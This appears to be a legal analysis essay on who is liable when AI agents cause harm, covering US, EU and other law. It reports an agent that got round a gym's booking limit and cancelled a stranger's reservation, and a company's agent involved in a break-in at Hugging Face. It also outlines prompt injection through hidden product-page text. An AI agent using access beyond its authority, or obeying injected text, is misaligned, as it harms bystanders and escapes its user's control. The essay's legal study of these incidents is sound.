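Comet's users give the Assistant fairly specific tasks. Suppose a user instead tells an agent to keep the household stocked for $200 a month, and weeks later it logs in to her grocery account and places an order while she is asleep. A court following the Ninth Circuit would probably still treat her as the person who accessed the grocer's website, because she supplied the password and chose the goal. The opinion does not require a user to be awake when the agent acts.

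Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent opens an account at a shop its user has never heard of. The CFAA requires intentional access, and she didn't intend to use that shop. The court views the agent as a tool, so it can't have the intention for her. The company that made the agent might not know about the visit. The court suggested that a company could be responsible if it exercised enough control, and Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where agents have greater autonomy. But if an agent acts independently of its user, the company may not have enough control over it either.

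The gym booking in Melbourne shows the problem, although American law did not apply to it. If Andrew Bird's copy of OpenClaw ran on his own computer, the arrangement resembled Comet's, because Anthropic's servers returned instructions and Bird's computer contacted the booking service. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Bird would be the one who accessed the service. But he had only asked whether the agent could move him up the waitlist, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he intentionally accessed anything without permission. An anti-hacking law like the CFAA might therefore make no one liable.

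The same reasoning points to OpenAI as the responsible party in the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. OpenAI's lack of knowledge would still make it hard to hold the company liable under a statute that requires intention.

Perplexity argued that the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, commented on the ruling and similarly wrote that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. This is a reasonable account of who enters a website, but it doesn't show that the user alone should pay when something goes wrong, because the makers of tools are often liable too. For example, a car manufacturer may have to pay if the brakes fail, even though the driver decides where the car goes.

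The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of case, including claims for injury. They also knew that the company had described its product in two ways. Amazon quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", which seems unlike a web browser filling in an address.

### The AI AGENT Act

The ruling leaves makers with an incentive not to identify their agents to websites. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and a maker that doesn't disclose its agent risks little under the CFAA, at least if the agent is designed like Comet. The AI AGENT Act would reward disclosure by guaranteeing access to agents that register and identify themselves.

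Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It had not become law as of 6 December, and it will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it first.

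The introduced bill has 25 pages, like the draft, and cites the same federal statutes. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) matches the draft on delegation, registration, duties and certification. That suggests no major changes, though a summary would not reveal small changes in wording.

Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would let users appoint a "custodial user agent", software they have expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for them. The authority would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The agent could shop, manage posts and change account settings on the same terms as the user, but it would get no greater access than the user has.

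The duty to admit agents would apply to services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. Amazon qualifies, but the gym's booking system almost certainly would not. The definition includes AI services, so the company behind a popular chatbot might have to let competitors' agents use it.

#### Registration

A provider of a custodial agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before the agent used a platform's interface. The commission could let providers register by attesting that they meet the rules. The commission or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and the commission could remove a provider that violated its duties. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so Bird would have had to register his personal assistant before sending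 it to a large American platform.

The draft guarantees access only to agents whose providers have registered, but it does not forbid other agents. A platform "may" refuse an agent from an unregistered provider, so it may also admit one by private agreement. Smaller websites would carry on as before. Using the guaranteed interface without registering would break the law.

Comet controls a user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that work this way. The bill provides a separate way for agents to access platforms. An unregistered Comet could probably keep using Amazon's site the way customers do, at least in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and Amazon could keep trying to detect and block it.

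#### Duties to the user

A registered agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It could use personal data only as needed for the job, and never for advertising. It could hand its authority to another company's agent only if the user expressly agreed, and the second agent would owe the same duties. No contract or click on a consent button could waive these requirements.

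These duties would also cover a platform's own assistant. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's Alexa, which would have to act in the shopper's interests rather than Amazon's. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, uses the term "double agent" for an assistant that secretly serves the platform.

The agent would also have to record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request. The user could order it to delete them, which would protect privacy but might destroy evidence that a third party harmed by the agent would need.

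Independent bodies could certify that agents meet the standards. Certified agents would be presumed to comply, but the FTC or anyone else bringing a complaint could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier could belong to a platform or agent provider, or get most of its income from a single one. Certifiers could still get all their income from the industry as a whole, and one that refused too many agents might lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

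The FTC would enforce the act as it does its own rules on unfair and deceptive practices, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty is a little over $50,000 per violation, so a fault that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost a company more than $50 million.

### Would the bill work?

Platforms are likely to object most to losing control over which agents they admit. In its petition for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, and that argument has more force against a law that compels them to admit agents. But the draft leaves the first decision with the platform. It could set security standards, limit the volume of requests and turn away an agent that failed to comply. It would then have to report the refusal to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow time to fix the problem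 (14 days, a figure Warner marked as provisional). The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's evidence.

Lost advertising revenue may be a bigger problem. Davis Wright Tremaine says agents might ignore advertisements and offers designed to prompt impulse purchases. A platform could charge heavy users for access, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing it, so it could not make up for the lost advertising. A shop that lost this revenue would probably charge its sellers more, and customers would pay some of the cost through higher prices. Supporters of the bill can reasonably answer that shoppers have no duty to look at advertisements.

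The main security worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A dishonest seller could add a line to a product page telling agents to buy ten of the item or send the customer's address elsewhere. Models sometimes mistake such text for the user's instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine also asks how far compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform. Registration would do little to prevent either danger, especially if a provider could simply attest that its agent was secure.

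But agents already visit these websites, and some hide that they are agents. If agents had a separate way to access a site, the platform could see which agent had made each request, notice when one was behaving strangely and block it without blocking the customer. This seems safer than the present arrangement if most agents use the separate access, although a thief's agent presumably would not.

Goodman's more basic objection is that nobody can yet reliably show why an agent did something. This only slightly weakens the duty to keep records, because the draft calls for records of actions, and an agent's harness can log each request. The duty of loyalty is harder to enforce. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a very expensive one, the agent may have misjudged her taste or favoured a hotel that pays the agent's maker, and the log would look much the same either way. Goodman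 does not consider this fatal, because a capable regulator could push companies to develop better auditing.

The competition argument for the bill has good precedents. In 1968 American regulators made telephone monopolies accept other companies' devices on their networks, and Congress later required them to let customers keep their numbers when switching providers. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) promises that start-ups will likewise compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to work with other companies' products, but Goodman notes that enforcing this against Apple and Meta has been difficult.

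Someone who favours open competition might also worry that an administration could use the register against an agent company it disliked, by delaying its registration or threatening to cancel it. The ruling for Perplexity already lets some agents shop without anyone's approval, but the bill would confirm that platforms may refuse agents that have not registered. The FTC, which would keep the register, has lost some of its independence since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Goodman thinks the registration requirement may assume more independence than the commission now has.

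The bill also does not determine who bears the loss when a registered agent makes an unauthorised purchase or misunderstands an instruction. It would have the FTC set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. The group would not have to consider harm to strangers, such as the customer on the gym's waitlist.

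## Whom can an injured person sue under American and other common law?

The customer who lost a place on the gym's waitlist would have to rely on much older law. Most of it is common law, the judge-made law that the United States, England, Canada and several other countries broadly share. Suppose the events reported in Melbourne had happened in California instead. The customer lost first place in the queue for one class, and the gym lost control of its booking rules and probably had to pay someone to investigate. The customer or the gym could consider suing Andrew Bird, the OpenClaw project, Anthropic or the company behind the booking software. The customer could also sue the gym.

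Nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, which matters more here than the involvement of AI. Negligence and product liability mostly deal with injured people and damaged property, while contracts often protect purely financial interests. Individuals can sue for a sum this small without a lawyer in California's small-claims courts, which hear their claims of up to $12,500, but they still need a legal ground.

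### Contract

Bird's gym membership is a contract. To win a claim under it, the gym would have to prove that Bird broke a term and that the breach caused it a loss. If the terms limited how far ahead members could book, or barred them from interfering with other people's reservations, Bird couldn't defend himself by showing that he had been careful, because a party who breaks a contract is usually liable without fault. This is therefore probably the gym's simplest claim. The gym could also sue over unauthorised access to its computers, but after *Amazon v. Perplexity* it would have trouble proving that Bird intended the access.

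Bird might reply that the agent made the bookings and he never agreed to them. Congress addressed a basic form of this argument in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a record without a person reviewing it at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

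That condition leaves most of the difficulty to state law. California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of evidence to prove it. If the agent booked an ordinary class, the gym could point to Bird's login, his standing request to book workouts and his attendance. The gym would have a weaker case if the agent had bought $900 of personal training that Bird had never mentioned. A court would then have to decide whether handing over a login was enough to make the purchase Bird's act.

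The same problem can arise earlier, when someone joins. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit asks whether people have received notice of a website's terms if their agent clicked the button accepting them. If the agent had opened Bird's account, Bird might deny that he agreed to the gym's rules, though a judge would have little sympathy for him if he had used the classes.

The E-SIGN Act doesn't help the displaced customer, because cancelling a stranger's reservation doesn't form a contract with the stranger. The customer's contract is with the gym, so the customer would have to prove that the gym had promised to offer free places in the order of the list and broke that promise by letting someone else cancel.

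An English court allowed damages for a similar loss in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911). An actress was one of 50 finalists for 12 theatre jobs, and the organiser failed to give her a fair opportunity to attend the selection. The court upheld an award of £100 for the lost chance, although nobody could show that she would have been chosen. First place on a gym class waitlist is also a chance, but it is worth a few dollars at most, and the gym's terms may exclude liability even for that.

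Bird normally has no contract with the other members, though competitors can be an exception to this rule. In 1897 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that two yacht owners who had entered a race under the same club rules had a contract with each other, so one had to pay for sinking the other's boat. A displaced customer could argue that the gym's booking rules create a similar contract, but people joining a gym don't usually think they are making promises to the other members.

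#### Blaming the chatbot

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. Its answer was that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt sought a refund, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

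Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone relies. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and likely to persuade judges elsewhere. It would help a customer whom the gym's own chatbot had misinformed, but it would be much less useful to the displaced customer in a claim against Bird, who had told that customer nothing.

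### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as an employee who orders supplies for a shop. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, the principal must want the agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so.

Software can't legally agree to anything, appear in court or pay damages. A comment in the 2006 Restatement rules out treating a computer program as an agent. It classes programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected. Lawyers still borrow the tests for human agents, and those tests give different answers for different parts of the gym episode.

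An agent has actual authority when the principal has communicated, in words or by conduct, that the agent may act. Bird asked whether the agent could move him up the list, but he did not instruct it to remove anybody. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a user may also give authority by repeatedly allowing a type of task without intervening. If Bird knew that the agent was booking beyond the gym's limit and kept the places, the gym could argue that he had authorised those bookings. That argument is much weaker for the cancellation, because it was a new kind of action.

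A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises this possibility for agents that make purchases. Bird asked the agent to restore the customer's place, which is good evidence that he did not approve. The case against him would be stronger if he had thanked the agent and gone to the class.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has permission. A shop that fills an order placed with a customer's login and card might be able to rely on this rule. The displaced customer couldn't, because they never dealt with the agent. The gym would also struggle to rely on it, because its system accepted the cancellation without checking whose reservation it was, and Bird had done nothing to suggest that he could cancel other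 people's bookings.

Vicarious liability would help the customer most. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful act at work even if the employer had forbidden it. California courts consider whether the act was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to make the employer bear the loss. Bird might well have to pay if he had employed a human assistant who cancelled a stranger's booking to get him into a class.

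Employer liability is hard to apply to software because the employee must first have committed a wrong, and a program has no legal duties to breach. A court could pretend that the program has such duties, or follow the Restatement and treat it as Bird's tool. But people are not automatically liable for their tools. If a lawnmower throws a blade because of a hidden flaw, the owner usually owes the injured neighbour nothing unless the owner was careless. The customer would therefore again have to prove that Bird was at fault.

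#### Treating a company as the agent

A company can be a legal agent even though its software can't. Stanford Law School suggests that a business that provides a purchasing service may be the agent of the customer who uses it. The business could then be liable to the customer if it exceeded its authority.

This is plausible for a company that runs a shopping agent on its own servers and acts for each customer. It does not describe OpenClaw well, because Steinberger's project published a program and Bird set up his own copy. Anthropic is a closer case, since its model chose the steps, but a court would have to find that Anthropic had agreed to act for Bird under his control. The displaced customer would also have to show that Anthropic had wronged them.

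### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on whether a software vendor can be its client's agent concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not any of the employers. Three other applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs.

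Federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. The law firm Seyfarth reports that she dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an "employment agency". Employers traditionally decided which applicants to reject at the first stage, and Mobley alleged that they had handed that job to Workday. Lin saw nothing in the discrimination laws that distinguished delegating the job to software from delegating it to a person.

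Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who would have no part in the decision if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. She kept to this distinction in May 2025, when she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the collective leaves out applicants who were screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

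The theory is weakest on control. An agent is supposed to act under the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the employer keeps a right of control even if it rarely uses it, because it can override a decision, switch off a feature or end the contract. That test alone would make many online services agents, since any subscriber can cancel, so Chang also considers how much of the decision the client has handed over. On this view, a vendor that supplies a searchable list of candidates only provides a tool, while a vendor whose software's recommendations recruiters almost always follow is an agent, even if the recruiters formally make the choice.

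On 22 June 2026 Lin went further under California's employment discrimination law. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, she held that an employer's agent is directly liable for what it does itself on the employer's behalf (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An applicant could therefore win against the vendor without first proving a case against each employer.

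The applicants have had less success getting evidence. According to Strydom, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which is held in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. It also held that lawyer-client privilege covered Workday's bias tests of one tool, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An injured person may therefore be allowed to sue the company that knows most about a system but not to see its test results.

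In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age law covers the applicants' claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). On 10 November the company asked her to break up the collective, which has more than 15,000 members according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). If she agrees, the members will have to pursue their claims individually. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. As of 6 December 2026 the case was pending, and no court had found that the tools discriminate or that Workday in fact acted as an agent.

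Mobley's argument depends on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents. The displaced gym customer has no comparable statute about waitlists. Chang concludes that someone who publishes a model's weights does not become the agent of an employer who downloads and runs them, because neither has agreed to any delegation. The employer alone would then be liable for discrimination.

### Developers as "shadow principals"

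Workday has contracts with the employers it serves. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, considers developers whose legal role is less clear. They design and market an agent and continue to shape what it does, often in ways the user can't see. Lee calls them shadow principals because they influence the agent somewhat as a principal would but fit no category in agency law. Courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and outsiders. Lee would keep agency law and adapt its existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for developers.

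The gym episode supports the diagnosis. Bird provided the goal, but Anthropic's training influenced whether the model would treat his question as permission to experiment on a stranger's reservation. A duty of loyalty is a less obvious remedy, because the agent served Bird's interest in moving up the list, and a loyal agent owes nothing special to the person it harmed. To help the displaced customer, an adapted duty would have to include some care for outsiders.

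Mark Riedl and Deven Desai would rely more on engineering. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), they point out that lawyers and computer scientists face the same problem, which is that nobody who delegates a task can list everything the agent should avoid. A human assistant can usually infer that "get me into the class" doesn't include removing other people. According to The Regulatory Review, they want developers to use agency law's idea of loyalty when training models to respect users' values. Besides the advance plans, they want agents to explain their actions afterwards.

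Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, is less confident that AI agents can be controlled. The usual methods of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and in large numbers.

Some controls don't depend on understanding the model. OpenClaw's harness could have checked every cancellation against a list of Bird's own reservations and blocked any that weren't on it. Desai and Riedl's approach works well for dangers like this, which a builder can describe in advance, but less well for actions nobody thought to list. No technical control compensates the victim when it fails, but evidence that a safeguard was easy to add can help the victim argue in court that leaving it out was careless.

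### Negligence

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Legislature noted when it considered a bill on AI defences. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm by doing so.

The displaced customer's claim would probably fail at the first of these. American courts generally don't let people sue in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, even though the loss was easy to foresee.

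The rule has an exception for special relationships. In 1979 the same court let a restaurant sue a builder over business it lost because of the builder's slow work on the premises, although the two had no contract. The customer might compare the booking-software company to that builder, since the company manages reservations for the gym's customers. This is a better argument than any the customer has against Anthropic or Bird. The gym's investigation costs are also financial losses, so the gym would face the same rule, but it could rely on its contract with the software company instead.

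Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that writing on AI liability deals mainly with physical harm, although only a small fraction of AI's uses risk causing it. Agents that shop, book and send messages will often cause losses of money or opportunity. The rule on financial loss may therefore defeat more claims involving these agents than questions about machine autonomy will.

Suppose Bird's agent had instead been trying to get him an earlier heart scan and had cancelled a stranger's appointment, and the stranger had a heart attack during the delay. A court would be much more willing to find a duty of care because the injury was bodily. The dispute would then be about what each defendant did.

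#### Who was careless?

The patient could argue that Bird gave an agent access to a live system without requiring approval for cancellations. Courts take a defendant's special knowledge into account, and they might expect the head of AI at a software company to know the risk better than most users. His agent had already got round one booking limit. Bird could answer that he had asked a question about the list and had no reason to think the system would let anybody cancel a stranger's appointment.

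Whether conduct was negligent can also depend on when it happened. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to change quickly. Supervising an agent loosely may seem reasonable today but negligent once better practices are common. The Australian government's advice to have people approve agents' actions, for example, followed the ABC report in August 2026, four months after the reported events.

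The case against the booking-software company is stronger. It failed to check whether users owned the records they were changing, which is one of the best-known mistakes in web software, and a check would have stopped a malicious person as well as an agent. The company might argue that the agent's intrusion was the real cause, but it would find it hard to call an intrusion unforeseeable when authorisation checks exist to prevent them.

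The patient would need evidence about testing and design to make a case against OpenClaw or Anthropic. That includes evidence of whether either knew that agents tended to try functions they had no permission to use, what a safeguard would have cost, and how much legitimate work it would have blocked. The company's own records would be better evidence of this than the transcript of one incident.

#### Foreseeing the kind of harm

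None of these defendants could have predicted that this agent would cancel this patient's scan, but negligence law doesn't require that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in Edinburgh under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took one of the lamps inside, it fell, and an explosion badly burned the younger boy. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp would burn a child, even though the explosion was hard to foresee.

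Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Almost any harm would be foreseeable under a description as broad as "an agent does something harmful", but almost none would be under one as narrow as "an agent uses a missing check to cancel the first name on a list". A patient's lawyer would propose something in between, such as "an agent harms outsiders by using whatever access it can find to complete a task". After the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, a model developer could hardly deny knowing of that danger, though an ordinary user who had never read about them would have a better excuse.

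#### Proving the cause

The patient must also show that the heart attack would not have happened if the defendant had taken more care. That is fairly simple for a missing authorisation check, since the check would have blocked the cancellation. It is harder for the model's training, because the same model may act differently each time it runs the same task. The patient could struggle to prove that different training would have led it to refuse on that occasion.

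Herbosch usefully compares this problem to medical malpractice cases in which the patient might have died even with good treatment. American states decide those cases differently. Some award damages for a lost chance of recovery. A California appeal court refused to do so in 1991, so a patient there generally has to prove that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. A person who had a 40% chance of avoiding the heart attack might be compensated for part of the loss in one state and get nothing in California.

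### Product liability

Under product liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In California it also protects bystanders, so the heart patient would not need to have bought anything from Anthropic or OpenClaw. It would not apply to Bird, who used the agent but didn't sell it. It would do little to help the gym or the displaced customer, because it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

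The patient would first have to show that the agent is a product. The traditional definition covers physical objects, and courts have often treated software as a service or as a set of ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the mother's product claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let the mother sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

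An agent's actions may fit this reasoning better than a chatbot's words do. Cancelling an appointment expresses no idea, so a developer would find it harder to claim that the lawsuit is about speech. But Conway's was an early ruling by a single trial judge and doesn't bind courts in California. OpenClaw's status is even less certain, because strict product liability normally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the program was free and open-source.

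#### What counts as a defect?

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a single bottle. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every unit. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

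Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters, so dangerous behavior looks like a design defect. Herbosch concedes that the usual distinction between design and manufacturing defects doesn't fit AI neatly, but proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would make a developer liable for bad data without a debate about whether it could have designed the model differently.

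The proposal works best where the training data differed from what the developer intended, such as when a developer meant to remove instructions for bypassing access controls but left thousands in by mistake. It is less convincing if the developer used exactly the data it wanted and the model learned to exploit loopholes anyway. The court would then need its own standard for "inadequate" data. If that meant data a reasonable developer would not have used, the claim would be close to ordinary negligence. A model may also learn bad behavior because training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, which is hard to describe as a fault in the data.

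A claim about the agent's design would probably be easier to prove. Frankfurt Kurnit says plaintiffs are likely to argue that the agent lacked adequate guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or had not been tested against foreseeable misuse. OpenClaw could reply that requiring approval for every step would make an agent nearly useless. The patient could reasonably answer that requiring approval only for cancellations would have interrupted Bird very little.

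Anthropic would probably point out that it had supplied only one component and that other people had chosen the tools and permissions. Under the usual rule, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. Steinberger's comment that the latest models would usually reject such behaviour could help the patient as evidence that a safer model was possible. The patient would still have to show that a safer model had been possible by April.

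A developer can also be liable for failing to warn. The patient never saw a warning and could not have acted on one, but might argue that Bird would have required approval if the developer had clearly warned him that agents might test functions on real accounts.

### California's AB 316

In all these claims, a defendant could argue that the AI acted on its own. California removed that defence with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of artificial intelligence covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which easily includes Bird's agent.

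The law also says that defendants may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) included none of this when Assembly Member Krell introduced it that January, and it covered only those who had developed or used AI. Legislators later added those who had modified AI, and in September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained.

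Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition stops a company from arguing, as Air Canada did, that its software is responsible for itself. It doesn't give anyone a new right to sue, and an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground.

Courts will find it hard to separate the forbidden defence from the permitted ones. Anthropic could not escape liability by arguing that Claude cancelled the heart scan autonomously, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen a model reacting to a simple question in that way. Both arguments rely on the fact that no person chose the action. A judge could distinguish them by requiring evidence of what Anthropic knew and tested, and by refusing to accept the model's independence as a sufficient answer.

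AB 316 does not settle which defendant pays either. Anthropic, OpenClaw and Bird all developed, modified or used the agent, so none of them could argue in defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously. Each could still blame the others, or blame the booking-software company for the missing check. If that company had no AI in its product, the prohibition would not apply to it, and it could make the autonomy argument, subject to the ordinary rules on causation.

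Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Since 1 October 2026, they have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated hiring tool, according to Mills. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested the tool for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. This rule is easier to apply than California's because it concerns only employers, whom discrimination law already holds responsible for hiring.

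In California, the heart patient could sue everyone in the chain. If several defendants were liable for the same injury, any one of them could have to pay all the medical bills and lost wages and then seek contributions from the others. For pain and suffering, each would generally owe only in proportion to its fault. If the software company were bankrupt, the other defendants would therefore have to cover its share of the medical bills, but the patient would not receive the company's share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

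## How do the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and China assign responsibility?

The heart patient would have a stronger product claim in the European Union than in California if the agent reached the market late enough for the new EU rules to apply. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws so that software counts as a product, companies must hand over evidence, and courts can presume a defect that a victim can't realistically prove. These changes wouldn't help the customer who lost a place on the gym's waitlist. Singapore, the United Kingdom and China all published guidance on agents or AI harm in 2026, but people injured there still have to rely on older law.

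| Rule | Who carries the main duty | Binding? | What an injured person gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including the maker of software | Yes, through national law | Compensation without proof of carelessness, for some kinds of harm |
| EU AI Act | The provider, with lighter duties for the deployer | Yes, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No compensation, though a breach can help to prove a defect |
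| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | The organisation that deploys the agent | No | Possible evidence of what reasonable care requires |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company authorised to answer for how a vehicle drives | Yes, for vehicles only | Nothing directly; an act of 2018 makes the insurer pay |
| UK legal statement on AI harms | Whoever is liable under existing law | No | A guide to existing claims |
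| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The company offering the service to the public | Yes | No separate right to compensation |
| China's 2026 guidelines on agents | Mainly government bodies, which are to develop the policy | No | No right to sue |

### The EU's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires member states to change their own laws. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software alone was a product. The new definition includes software, and the directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble) say it doesn't matter whether people install a program or reach it through the cloud. A model on Anthropic's servers should therefore count as a product.

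As in California, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside an agent, can be liable alongside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. No contract can take away these rights.

A company also can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective model and a missing check in the booking software together caused the heart attack, the model's developer would owe the patient full compensation. It could then try to recover some of the money from the software company.

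The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw would probably qualify for this exemption unless a business supplied it. Andrew Bird would not be liable as a manufacturer either, because he set up his copy for private use. That would leave Anthropic and the booking-software company as the parties that could be liable.

#### Which losses count

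Only individuals can claim under the directive, so neither the gym nor Hugging Face could use it to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. The harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Data used for professional purposes and property used only for work don't count. A manufacturer could therefore be liable if its agent wiped a family's photographs, but not if it wiped a shop's customer records.

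The directive covers financial losses only if they result from one of these harms. The heart patient could claim lost wages, but someone whose agent bought $900 of unwanted personal training would have no claim under it. Claims for purely financial losses fall under contract and other national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make carelessness easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

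#### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it, what other products they are likely to connect to it, and whether it can learn or acquire new features after its release. A developer that sells a model for use in agents would struggle to argue that it did not expect anyone to connect the model to a booking system.

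Courts judge the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. A model that runs on the developer's servers could remain under the developer's control long after the first sale. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the patient could not win just by citing Steinberger's comment that the latest models would usually refuse to do what Bird's agent did.

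#### Evidence and presumptions

If the patient presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court would have to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as the agent's logs and earlier tests showing that the model tried to use functions it had no permission to use. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters when it consists of thousands of pages of transcripts.

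If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the patient establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.

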